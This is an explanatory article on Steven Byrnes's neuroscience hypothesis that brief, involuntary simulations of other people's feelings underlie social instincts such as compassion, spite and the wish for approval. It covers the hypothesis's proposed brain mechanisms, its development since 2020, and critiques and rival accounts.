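# Steven Byrnes's hypothesis that brief simulations of other people's feelings underlie human social instincts

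## What problem does the hypothesis try to solve?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed a mechanism called transient empathetic simulation to explain how the human brain produces social feelings such as compassion, spite, pride and guilt. Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human mind, and he took up neuroscience in 2019 partly because he hoped to learn how such a system could come to care about people. He introduced the idea in an October 2020 talk, *“Little glimpses of empathy” as the foundation for social emotions*. In his example, you are hurt and scared, and when you tell your friend Bob, he laughs at you. Byrnes asked what in the brain immediately causes the sting. He suggested that when you recognise the sound as laughter, you briefly feel some of Bob's playful mood, and a circuit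 that is active while you are hurt responds to that feeling with distress.

Byrnes's general hypothesis is that when you think about another person, your brain briefly and involuntarily activates the feeling you attribute to them. He proposes that innate circuits respond to that activation with a feeling or a reward of your own, which may be kind or cruel.

In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the circuits that make mockery hurt have no direct access to the fact that someone is laughing at you. He therefore looks for a less direct explanation than simply saying that mockery hurts.

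### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts "learn from scratch". A part learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that starts from random weights fits the definition, as does a blank memory stick. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, part of a series he began in 2022, Byrnes says the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala all learn from scratch. He calls them the Learning Subsystem, and together they make up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume.

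The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks the genome specifies its circuits directly. He borrows the programmers' term "business logic" for the rules in these circuits, which serve particular needs, such as producing goosebumps in the cold. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes active when the body is short of food. It causes hunger, makes food rewarding, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The Steering Subsystem also contains the innate drives, which are the built-in sources of reward and aversion. They correspond roughly to the reward function in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a score. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that differences in the signals from these drives are the main reason squirrels' and humans' cortexes learn different skills.

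Each subsystem has its own senses. A mouse runs from an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a bird, and the detector for that blob is in the brainstem. It could not be in the visual cortex. Some neurons there may well come to respond to expanding blobs, but which ones do depends on the individual mouse's history, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons should trigger an escape reflex.

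### The symbol grounding problem

A crude detector is enough for birds of prey, but much of what matters in human social life has no such visible signature. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post from April 2022 that he has since revised, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. To take offence, you have to know who Rita is, follow her grammar, know something about politics and draw the implication. That knowledge is in the world-model, the store of concepts that the cortex builds from experience, and its entries have no labels. In his fullest statement of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes caricatures an entry as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Yet the combination of entries for Rita's insult has to set off a particular reaction in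 the hypothalamus or brainstem, and the combination for "Rita thinks I'm brilliant" has to set off a different one.

The genome cannot wire up the right neurons in advance, because your concept of Rita did not exist until you met her. To learn the connection, the brain would need ground truth, a signal that supplies the correct answer after the fact. Nothing within a single lifetime obviously supplies the correct answer to "should I feel insulted now?". Natural selection provides such a signal only over many generations, so it cannot train the synapses in one person's brain.

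The cortex's specialised regions help only a little. The genome might reliably send sounds to one region and sights to another, but "Jun told me that Xiu thinks I'm cute" and "Jun told me that Fang thinks I'm cute" consist of the same kinds of data and may provoke very different feelings.

Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk, notes that the phrase comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how abstract symbols connect to the things they refer to. Byrnes asks a narrower question about how fixed circuits can react to the right learned concepts when the genome contains no information about how a given brain will encode them.

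Byrnes thinks the reaction is innate and so needs explaining, rather than something people learn because esteem is useful. He would be far more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his goals. Children crave admiration from a very early age, even in situations where he can't see what they gain from it. The craving also varies from person to person, much as sensitivity to pain does, and some psychopaths apparently lack it. These are everyday observations, and a sceptic could reply that children learn that approval is generally useful and then seek it even when it isn't.

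### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

The difficulty of the grounding problem depends on this premise, which is weaker than the phrase suggests. Byrnes allows the cortex innate learning rules, an innate large-scale wiring plan and innate settings such as learning rates. Even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would satisfy his definition. But he rules out innate content, such as a patch of cortex with useful inborn knowledge of faces or minds.

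Many cognitive scientists think that such content exists. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among his likely opponents. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a current form of the view in *Innateness in Mind*. He points out that both sides agree that people learn a great deal, but disagree about whether they do so with a few general mechanisms or with many specialised ones that already encode information about their subject. He considers a faculty for representing other people's mental states a candidate for a specialised mechanism. As evidence, he looks for knowledge that natural selection would plausibly have favoured, that people everywhere have, and that appears in infancy with little chance to learn it. Specialised mechanisms have precedents in animals. A Saharan desert ant wanders in search of food and then heads straight home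 over featureless ground, because it has kept a running tally of its headings (from the sun) and its distances (from its steps). This tallying is hard to describe as a gradual strengthening of associations.

If Carruthers is right about a mentalising faculty, and if it is in the cortex, Byrnes's problem is smaller. A faculty with a built-in place for "what this person feels about me" would give the genome a fixed location to connect social instincts to. The hypothesis would still need to explain how the brain links a remark about politics to that location.

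Byrnes replies that evidence from infants seldom settles the matter. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and a behaviour present at birth may come from the brainstem. In the comments on *The short-term predictor*, another post in his series, a reader gave the example of the newborn opossum, which climbs into its mother's pouch and latches on to a teat after a gestation of 11 to 13 days. Byrnes answered that infant rats appear to suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex.

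In support of the premise, Byrnes argues that the cortex looks broadly alike throughout, which suits a general learning algorithm better than a collection of purpose-built modules. He also points to places where the brain seems to mix incoming signals at random on a small scale, including the cerebellum, with its 50 billion granule cells. Later stages would have to learn to use such a mixture, since a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the connections one by one. The Asterisk essayist adds a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if the fixed rules were there, but it does not show that the cortex starts without knowledge. Byrnes is confident mainly because explanations built on the premise keep working out to his satisfaction, and other people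 can weigh that only by judging the explanations.

The same reader suggested a compromise in which the genome presets a few of the learner's connections, so that it works tolerably from birth and improves from there. Byrnes doubted this, but said that it would change little, because the eventual meaning of any particular neuron would still not be fixed reliably enough for the genome to use. For the grounding problem, whether the connections are perfectly random at birth matters less than whether any cortical neurons keep, into adulthood, a meaning that evolution could build on.

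Byrnes also accepts that if no circuit could connect social instincts to a cortex of this kind, that would be a reason to reject learning from scratch, along with much of what he has built on it. He kept this concession in the January 2026 revision of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, but said he does not think rejecting learning from scratch is the right conclusion.

### Short-term predictors

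The first piece of his solution is a kind of learning circuit that he calls a short-term predictor, or in earlier posts a Thought Assessor. It has three connections:

- The **context** is a large bundle of input signals, many of them irrelevant, including activity in the world-model.
- The **supervisor** is the one signal that the circuit learns to anticipate, such as a reaction in the Steering Subsystem.
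- The **output** is the circuit's running forecast of the supervisor.

In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens the context lines that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor. Machine-learning researchers would call this supervised learning. The supervisor serves as the label, and the difference between the label and the output is the error that drives each update.

To explain fear of spiders, Byrnes supposes that the brainstem has an innate detector for skittering things. It fires at many spiders and also at centipedes, but misses an odd-looking spider that sits still. When it fires, physiological arousal rises, with a faster heartbeat and a jittery feeling. A short-term predictor receives the world-model as context and uses the arousal as its supervisory signal. After some encounters, it responds to world-model entries that were active around the time of the arousal,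 such as the detailed look of a spider, the word "spider" or a certain corner of the basement. The entries need no labels because the predictor selects them by their timing.

The predictor's output can also trigger the reaction by itself. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the Steering Subsystem produces whatever the predictor forecasts. Imagining a spider, or being told that one is behind you, activates your spider concept. This makes the predictor fire, which causes arousal even though you don't see a spider.

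So a fixed circuit can react to a learned concept if something in the Steering Subsystem signals when to learn. For spiders, the innate detector does this. There might also be an innate detector for sneers, but there is none for a remark about politics that implies you are stupid.

### Transient empathetic simulation

To get around this problem, Byrnes proposes reusing predictors that have already learned from your own feelings, for which a supervisor is always available. When you take a punch in the stomach, you cringe, and a predictor learns to link the world-model entries for "a punch in my stomach" with cringing. The entries for "a punch in his stomach" partly overlap with these, so when you watch someone else take the punch, the predictor should send a weaker cringe signal down to the Steering Subsystem. An innate circuit can use that signal as a sign that another person is feeling something.

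Such a signal is a transient empathetic simulation, in which a feeling you attribute to someone else is involuntarily activated for a fraction of a second. On this hypothesis, understanding Rita's remark calls up, among much else, the scorn or displeasure you take her to feel, and a fixed circuit can respond to that without any grasp of politics. The punch example dates from 2022. Overlap alone does not explain how the brain tells another person's cringe from your own. In his 2024 sketch, Byrnes tries to explain this with brief shifts of attention and changes in learning rate.

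Only feelings can play this role. If you picture Rita looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem has no signal for saxophones, but it does have signals for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps. Byrnes also concedes that "simulation" may be too grand a word. You may simply have learned to associate what you see with some feeling-related concept, without really taking the other person's perspective.

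A transient simulation is faster than ordinary empathy and takes less effort. Putting yourself in someone's shoes is often deliberate and may take a second or two, whereas a transient simulation happens automatically, much as seeing a chair brings the concept "chair" to mind. In ordinary empathy, as Byrnes models it, the other person's feeling spreads into your own, so you share his misery, dislike it, and want either to help him or to shut him out. In a transient simulation, the two feelings stay separate, and your reaction depends on the combination. A friend's pleasure may please you, but so may a rival's suffering (schadenfreude), and if you are angry with someone, his cheerful calm can make you angrier. If you had really taken his point of view, his cheerfulness would have displaced your anger, and you would probably have seen his side.

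Envy was another of Byrnes's early examples. Someone else is happy, you are not, and the glimpse of their happiness is unpleasant. He now doubts this account and suspects that envy is frustrated craving, much like what you might feel when a shop is out of the juice you wanted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes emotional contagion (catching a mood from others), empathy proper (sharing another person's feeling while aware that it is theirs), sympathy (concern for someone in trouble) and personal distress (being upset for oneself by another person's trouble). Byrnes's simulation matches none of these and is better understood as a signal that might come before any of them. Stotland's much looser 1969 definition is closer, since it counted any emotional reaction to another person's emotion as empathy, including envy and schadenfreude. But Byrnes is describing what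 he thinks triggers such reactions, not the reactions themselves.

Byrnes supports the idea partly by introspection. When a friend is impressed by something he did, he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines the friend's feeling. He also argues by elimination: given the rest of his model, he can think of no other way to build most social instincts. Any doubt about learning from scratch also weakens this argument, because a brain with innate social concepts would have other ways to build them.

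### How the idea developed

In the 2020 talk, Byrnes spoke of "little glimpses of empathy" and said he was brainstorming. He placed the idea within his two-subsystem model in the April 2022 post and adopted the present name in a July 2024 revision.

Since his first weeks of studying neuroscience, Byrnes had been bothered by the question of how the brain distinguishes a simulation of someone else's feeling from a thought about one's own. If Zoe is yelling at you, a flicker of anger in your cortex might be a simulation of her anger or part of a thought about getting angry yourself later. The two call for different reactions, so the hypothalamus and brainstem must have some way to tell them apart. In April 2024, in *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*, he proposed that the clue was where your attention rests, which is somewhere in your own body when you think about your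 own feelings and on Zoe when you think about hers. He had withdrawn the claim by September. In his November 2024 sketch he proposed a different mechanism, and in a footnote there he calls the April post wrong. He released the third version of the sketch on 27 May 2026 as a 26-page preprint, also titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

In the sketch, Byrnes calls the background (the two subsystems and the grounding problem) "rock-solid", along with the innate detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism and the reading-out of simulations. He describes the specific drives he builds on them, such as compassion and spite, as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". A nativist such as Carruthers would doubt even the background. Even the essayist in Asterisk, who shares Byrnes's view that the steering system has lessons for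 AI, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

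## How could the brain register another person's feelings separately from its own?

Byrnes's 2022 account predicts that you will cringe weakly when you watch someone get punched in the stomach, because the thought overlaps with that of being punched yourself. A footnote in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* raises two difficulties. The Steering Subsystem has to distinguish this weak signal from other passing feelings, such as the twinge you get when you imagine how a plan might turn out, and learning ought to remove the signal altogether.

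A short-term predictor learns from its errors. You watch a stranger take a punch, the predictor forecasts a cringe, nothing hits you, and the error lowers the forecast for next time. Suppose that your own punch produces a response of 1 and the stranger's produces 0.5, that the correct response to the stranger's is 0, and that each exposure removes a fifth of the remaining error. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

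response after *n* exposures = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

After ten exposures, the response is about 0.05. With a learning rate of 0 instead of 0.2, the response stays at 0.5 no matter how many punches you see.

The thought of a punch to his stomach overlaps with the thought of a punch to yours, but the predictor can learn to respond only to the second. It can keep a positive weight on "punch" and learn a negative weight on "his" that cancels it, while still triggering a full-strength cringe when the stomach is yours.

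Adults still cringe when they see someone else get punched, but Byrnes has a second explanation for this. Tensing your stomach unnecessarily does little harm, while failing to tense before a real punch can do a lot, so he would accept 50 false alarms to avoid one injury. A well-designed predictor would therefore learn very slowly from false alarms, and most people rarely see a punch up close. The example shows how overlap could produce a signal, but the cringe might last even without a special mechanism to keep it from being unlearned.

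Byrnes's 2022 solution was for the Steering Subsystem to withhold the error signal whenever a thought was about someone else's feelings. He still had to explain how a circuit with no understanding of the world could detect such thoughts.

### A reflex that redirects attention

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain registers another person's feelings separately from its own through a sequence that takes a fraction of a second. Suppose you notice Zoe across the room.

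1. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to crude signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a human gait.
2. The detectors switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that Byrnes called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is another member of the same species.)
3. An orienting reflex turns your eyes and your attention to Zoe, so your cortex is now modelling her and not your daydream.
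4. The flag briefly withdraws your attention from interoception, the sense of your own body's state.
5. The cortex's concepts for bodily feelings no longer have to match your body, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe.
6. A short-term predictor reads those concepts and sends its output to the Steering Subsystem. Because the flag is on, circuits there can treat the output as Zoe's feeling.

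In April 2026 Byrnes renamed the flag the "social attention reflex" to emphasize its similarity to the startle reflex. Short-term predictors can learn to trigger it, so it also activates when you just think of Zoe.

A comparison with vision helps explain steps 4 and 5. When you look at a swamp and pay attention to it, your visual concepts have to match the input from your eyes. But you can also picture a singer's new dress while staring at the swamp, and then those concepts no longer have to match that input. Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem can loosen the link between feeling-concepts and the body in the same way. He argues that people would not notice this because they are bad at noticing any brief gap in attention. In change blindness experiments, for example, viewers miss large changes to a scene.

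The predictor in step 6 learns only while you are attending to your own body. Your concept of arousal then correlates with your actual arousal, so the predictor can find the right concept among the unlabelled ones. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that machine-learning researchers train to locate a concept inside a neural network. If the predictor kept learning while you read a novel, the hero's rage would be active in your cortex while your body was only mildly angry, or not angry at all, which would weaken the correlation. So when you think about other people, the predictor still gives an output, but its learning rate is zero. This is the case in which the response stays at 0.5.

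Replying to a reader, Byrnes used a smile as an example. You learn from your own life that smiling goes with pleasure, and a predictor learns that your concept of pleasure goes with the innate pleasure signal. When you later see someone smile, this activates the smile concept, which weakly activates the pleasure concept, which weakly activates the predictor.

One reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" and the experience of happiness have enough in common for Byrnes's hypothesis to work. If they did, people could make themselves feel good all day by telling themselves that their friends were happy. Byrnes answered that people can't simply choose what to believe. He also thinks that wishing a friend were happy doesn't overlap in the right way with believing that she is, but others can't assess this claim because his reasons involve details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to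 discuss publicly.

The reader suggested that the brain has innate detectors for facial expressions, which would make the proposed mechanism unnecessary. Byrnes thinks such detectors explain at most a small part of human social instincts, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

Another critic questioned how selective involuntary attention is, arguing that if a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, you attend to both, so you should become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that you do, very slightly. After one incident, the bike is such weak evidence of danger that you wouldn't notice the effect in a different room. If you saw spiders on five bikes in five places over a few months, you could feel the effect.

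### Two predictions about Zoe

The brain can have more than one predictor for the same signal. In Byrnes's 2024 example, Zoe is your tyrannical boss, and conversations with her are stressful. One predictor of physiological arousal takes visual concepts as its context and learns while you attend to what you see. It learns to raise your arousal when Zoe seems to be heading for your desk. The other takes interoceptive concepts as its context and learns while you attend to your own body. It learns only that the feeling of arousal goes with arousal, but this seemingly trivial association translates an unlabelled concept into a signal that the Steering Subsystem can use.

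If Zoe walks over in a good mood, the visual predictor's output is high because the next ten minutes will be unpleasant for you, while the interoceptive predictor's output is low because she seems relaxed. If she looks harassed, both are high. The Steering Subsystem receives your stake in the encounter and her apparent state as separate signals, and can react to the combination.

Byrnes rewrote this part in May 2026, partly to remove what his changelog calls "muddled thinking". The current text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the interoceptive predictor as an "interoceptive concept finder", with a gate that passes its output to the social circuits only while the social attention reflex is active. He still thinks the brain has both kinds of predictor. He adds that the concept finder would be useful even to a solitary animal, since it signals to the Steering Subsystem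 what feelings a plan might lead to.

### Why only feelings get through

You can also work out whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing. Byrnes regards this as a separate ability that has little to do with the reflex. If anything, the reflex interferes with it by pulling your attention to what you yourself see and hear. The Steering Subsystem also has no signal for the moon or for saxophones. His theory therefore implies that social instincts can react directly only to what someone seems to feel, including pain, temperature and gentle touch, and not to what they see or think.

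A commenter on a related essay doubted even that. When he imagined a rival's happiness annoying him, he seemed to be reacting to the rival's smiling, carefree behaviour and not to any inner state. Byrnes, also relying on introspection, offered a counterexample in which Alice steals your kettle, burns her fingers on it while alone, and never sees another human being again. The thought is still satisfying, although there is no social behaviour to react to. He also finds that imagining Alice cheerful feels quite different from imagining her acting cheerful while miserable.

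Byrnes concedes that the "simulation" may be no more than a learned association, so the Steering Subsystem receives only your impression of Zoe. If you misread her, your social instincts react to that mistaken impression.

### Does empathy arise by default?

The main rival explanation doesn't involve a special reflex. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge starts from much the same picture of the brain as Byrnes, in which the cortex learns from scratch and there are a small number of innate rewards. An animal can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it learns a reward model, which estimates the value of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones. The world-model would need at least twice the storage and data to represent "pain when it happens to me" and "pain when it happens to others" as unrelated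 concepts. If the two share most of their representation, the reward model will treat other people's pain as somewhat bad because it has learned that your own is. On this view, even an animal with purely selfish rewards ends up with some concern for others, which evolution can then strengthen or suppress. Marc Carauleanu, who has worked on "self-other overlap" training for language models, has made similar claims.

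Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. The two taste different, so the brain learns a separate value for each. The thoughts "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" differ at least as much, because only the first involves food reaching your own stomach. Whenever the brain's reward model predicts a reward for you from Ahmed's meal, none arrives, and the error updates the model. Byrnes thinks the spillover would last less than five minutes.

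He concedes that it would exist briefly. A child who loves tofu may well like the look of feta until the first bite, and a baby who enjoys hugs may, for a moment, enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also agrees that the overlap between the concepts is permanent, and his own theory relies on it. The two men disagree about what keeps the overlap motivating once the learner has learned the difference.

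Byrnes and Millidge are fairly close on that point. When Byrnes raised the objection in a comment on Millidge's essay in 2023, Millidge answered that people often do lose empathy with age and exposure. He suggested that where they don't, another mechanism might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and issue a reward or punishment accordingly. That is the kind of evolved addition Byrnes was asking for, and he asked how it would work. Evidence that people grow numb would not settle the argument, because Byrnes also expects some numbing as people learn to steer their attention away from unpleasant sights.

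In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit proposed another route to empathy. He argued that other people are the most important and least predictable part of our environment, and that the easiest way to predict them is to run the same situation through our own brains, which stirs up similar feelings. Byrnes accepts that such simulations happen by default, but he denies that they make you care. Remembering how you picked up tofu may help you work out how to pick up feta, but it does not make feta taste better. Similarly, a sociopath who sees someone else get punched might be reminded of his own pain, notice that nothing hurts, and carry on. Another commenter's experience supports this. When he turns a losing game around, he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay, and it makes him chuckle.

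The commenter also argued that kindness might become a habit without any extra circuitry, because young humans depend on others, so other people's wellbeing predicts their own. Byrnes replied that he didn't drive as a child, because it was illegal and dangerous, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. He added that adolescents are notorious for ignoring their parents' wellbeing while they still depend on them. The commenter objected that kindness, unlike not driving, remains beneficial in almost every environment. Byrnes answered that this would be kindness out of self-interest, and that such a person will betray you when circumstances change.

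The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thought that people avoid this by turning useful rules into moral principles. Byrnes objected that wearing comfortable shoes is also a useful rule, and nobody moralises about it. Barnett agreed that only some rules become moral ones, and suspected that these are the rules that help others trust us. His account is better at explaining why people keep promises than why they wince at a stranger's injury.

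### Where Byrnes places the parts

Byrnes is much less sure of the anatomy than of the sequence of steps.

| Part | Suggested location or signal | Byrnes's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors for people | Superior colliculus (sight) and inferior colliculus (sound), both in the brainstem | The visual ones may be in the neighbouring parabigeminal nucleus |
| Social attention reflex | Medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus | A guess; could be elsewhere in the hypothalamus |
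| Shifts of attention | Acetylcholine, possibly with adrenergic neurons | Serotonin might withdraw attention instead; no strong opinion |
| Control of learning rate | An error signal set to zero, or a separate signal | Might be only a side effect of weaker activity in the cortex |
| Arousal predictor using sights and sounds | Amygdala | A guess |
| Arousal predictor using bodily feelings | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex | Since 2026 also the insula, precuneus or nucleus accumbens: "I really don't know" |

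### Evidence for the steps

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors. Nearly all animals mate with, fight and care for members of their own species in ways they don't do with anything else, so something innate must detect those members. *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* cites a 1991 paper by Morton and Johnson as evidence for a face detector in the human brainstem. That paper drew on experiments in which newborns turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. The experiments are good evidence for an inborn preference, but the detector's location in the brainstem is only inferred. Byrnes also warns that some research on the superior colliculus uses methods he distrusts. He suggests finding the face-detecting cells and tracing their outputs, which should lead to the cells that run the social attention reflex, among others.

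Byrnes points to certain acetylcholine-releasing cells in the striatum, which pause when an animal orients to something, as evidence of a link between attention and learning. His hypothesis requires a more specific effect, in which predictors of your own feelings stop learning while you think about someone else's. He cites no experiment showing this, or showing that attention to the body drops briefly when a person comes into view. His argument for both steps is that they would keep the other person's feeling separate from yours.

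There is more evidence that the two kinds of feeling share something. In a typical brain-imaging experiment, a volunteer in a scanner receives a painful stimulus or learns that someone else is receiving one, and the researchers look for regions that respond in both cases. Heyes (2018), reviewing research on empathy, names the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex as areas where another person's emotion automatically triggers a bodily response. The trigger can be a wince, a scream, a needle entering flesh or a verbal description. The speed of the response and the range of triggers fit Byrnes's and Millidge's proposals equally well. A scanner also averages over so many neurons that two populations of neurons in one region can look like a single shared response.

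The timing of brain responses may be more informative. Millidge describes a study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents that used magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity by the millisecond. Both groups at first responded to either side's pain, but then the response to the other side's pain was suppressed while the response to their own side's grew. Byrnes would expect roughly this pattern, a fast, indiscriminate signal followed by a reaction that depends on the relationship, although Millidge interprets it as default empathy that the cortex has learned to inhibit. Millidge also cites a finding that rats became more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive shocks. The other rat's state seems to have spread to the observer, so the finding does little to explain how a brain could keep the two states separate.

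Readers often ask whether Byrnes's hypothesis is just about mirror neurons, the cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma discovered them in the 1990s. Millidge thinks that any world-model with a concept of grasping would contain such cells. In *Mesmerising mirror neurons* (2010), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that they are a product of associative learning and that their importance has been exaggerated. *Where do mirror neurons come from?* explains that people often see and do the same action at about the same time, which strengthens the connections between the sensory and motor neurons involved. You feel your own smile but see other people's, and this kind of learning could help Byrnes fill that gap in his smile example.

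The philosophical paper *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* gives mirror neurons only a "fairly minimal role" in understanding others. Heyes and Catmur, quoted in the lecture *Motor Mindreading?*, say that mirror areas encode concrete actions, such as opening a particular bottle, and not the abstract goal of opening. If so, these areas are unlikely to encode a thought like "Zoe is stressed". Byrnes calls much of the mirror-neuron literature a "dumpster fire" and avoids the term "mirror neurons". His hypothesis requires an overlap between concepts of feelings, which could exist whatever mirror neurons in monkeys turn out to do.

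## How would a glimpse of someone's feelings produce compassion, spite or a wish for approval?

A signal that Zoe is in pain does not by itself make you want to help her. Some further circuit has to turn it into a reward or punishment of your own, and the result has to be different for a friend and for someone you hate. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls his candidate the "compassion / spite circuit". It has three inputs:

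- **Perceived pleasure** is how good or bad the other person seems to feel.
- **Friend or enemy** is a setting that goes with whomever you are thinking about. It is positive for people who feel like they're on your side and negative for people you hate.
- **Arousal** is the momentary jump in your own physiological arousal when you notice and recognise the person. It tracks how much is at stake for you.

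Byrnes draws the circuit as boxes and arrows. This schematic formula paraphrases his diagrams:

reward = friend/enemy × arousal × perceived pleasure

It applies only while the social attention reflex is active.

Byrnes's own example is a boss and a neighbour, both of whom you like. You react more strongly to the boss's moods because more depends on them. With invented numbers, and an enemy added for comparison:

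| Who is upset | Friend/enemy | Arousal | Perceived pleasure | Your reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly boss | +1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Friendly neighbour | +1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Enemy | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The arousal in the formula is your own, not a simulation of the other person's.

Simply multiplying by arousal probably doesn't work at the extremes. Byrnes thinks very high arousal is unpleasant in itself, a state he identifies with feeling overwhelmed. He also suspects that arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse, not just social ones.

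### Friend or enemy

An extremely negative friend-or-enemy setting amounts to an instruction to attack. Byrnes thinks the setting depends mostly on other instincts that he hasn't worked out. He does suggest that if good things happen when you are around someone, such as getting food when you are hungry, the thought of that person becomes pleasant, which moves the setting towards "friend".

Byrnes expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness in the hypothalamus. The two groups could trigger different behaviour, so seeing someone as a friend would be more than the opposite of seeing them as an enemy.

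A commenter on *Social drives 1*, Byrnes's November 2025 follow-up, raised the difficult cases of people who admire their rivals and soldiers who feel compassion for wounded opponents. Byrnes answered that the friend-or-enemy setting depends on which aspect of a person you are attending to, and can flip within a second or two. You might think of Genghis Khan as an enemy when you consider his massacres and as a friend when you consider his talent for leadership, but not as both at the same instant.

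Because the setting can flip so quickly, the theory can fit almost any mixture of feelings, which makes it hard to refute. The commenter couldn't tell whether such answers came from a consistent model or were just plausible suggestions, and Byrnes agreed that many were low-confidence brainstorming. The commenter proposed recording brow and cheek muscles while prompts alternate between a rival's good and bad qualities. If Byrnes is right, the frowning and smiling muscles should activate alternately. Byrnes doubted that the result would settle much, because two reactions in quick succession could look simultaneous.

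### Why the same circuit would make people want approval

A wish to be admired seems to need more information than this circuit has. It registers that Zoe is pleased, but not that she is pleased with you. Byrnes thinks that the timing makes up for this:

1. Zoe looks you in the eye. A detector in your brainstem responds, your social attention reflex fires and your arousal jumps.
2. Zoe has just turned her attention to you, so she is probably thinking about you.
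3. The circuit responds to how she seems to feel. If she is a friend and seems pleased, you get a reward.
4. Your brain attaches value to whatever concept was active just before the reward, which is something like "Zoe is pleased with me".

The same thing happens when someone turns to face you in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". During a conversation, the reflex may fire once a second or more. But you can also overhear someone in the next room who doesn't know you exist, and rewards on those occasions would teach you to care how people feel in general. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds that detectors for being noticed are probably ancient, since a mouse in hiding should run once a fox turns towards it.

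If this is right, the wish for approval is a side effect of compassion plus the usual circumstances of social life. You would also feel slightly stung when a friend greets you while upset about something unrelated to you.

Byrnes used to think that people want to be admired by those they admire. He now thinks they want admiration from people with whom interactions feel important, unless they see those people as enemies. A compliment from a boss you only mildly like can still make your day. People may seem important because of an innate reaction, for example to someone who is tall and therefore dangerous in a fight, or because you have learned that they can affect your life. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

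The two versions often make the same prediction, because someone you admire can hurt you by rejecting you. They differ in cases like the boss, where Byrnes relies on everyday experience.

### Four kinds of reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires into four groups. All four involve the same circuit.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
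|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to feel good about you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes has written much less about the hostile pair, which *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes as the friendly pair with the sign flipped. In his example, Ahab has hurt Bob, and Bob wants Ahab to suffer, preferably while thinking about Bob, as Ahab would if Bob were punching him in the face. Byrnes thinks this desire can be satisfied, like hunger, which is why the winner of a bar fight usually doesn't keep kicking the loser for hours. He suggests this is also why guilty people punish themselves, since their suffering may use up the other person's anger.

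### Sympathy and dehumanization

Sympathy Reward gives you a reason to relieve a friend's suffering, but also to stop noticing it. Byrnes lists five ways of doing that, each corresponding to part of the formula. You can avoid thinking about the person, or think about them without seeing them as a person, for example by focusing on their deformities instead of their face. In both cases, the reflex doesn't fire. You can come to see them as an enemy, which flips the sign of the reward, or as unimportant, which lowers your arousal. Or you can convince yourself that they are doing fine.

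On this account, people dehumanize others partly to escape the discomfort of compassion. A slave-owner who felt nothing for slaves would have no such motive to think of them as less than human. Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that love and other drives play a part, and that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate because others admire compassion. Where people admire viciousness instead, that last motive would discourage compassion.

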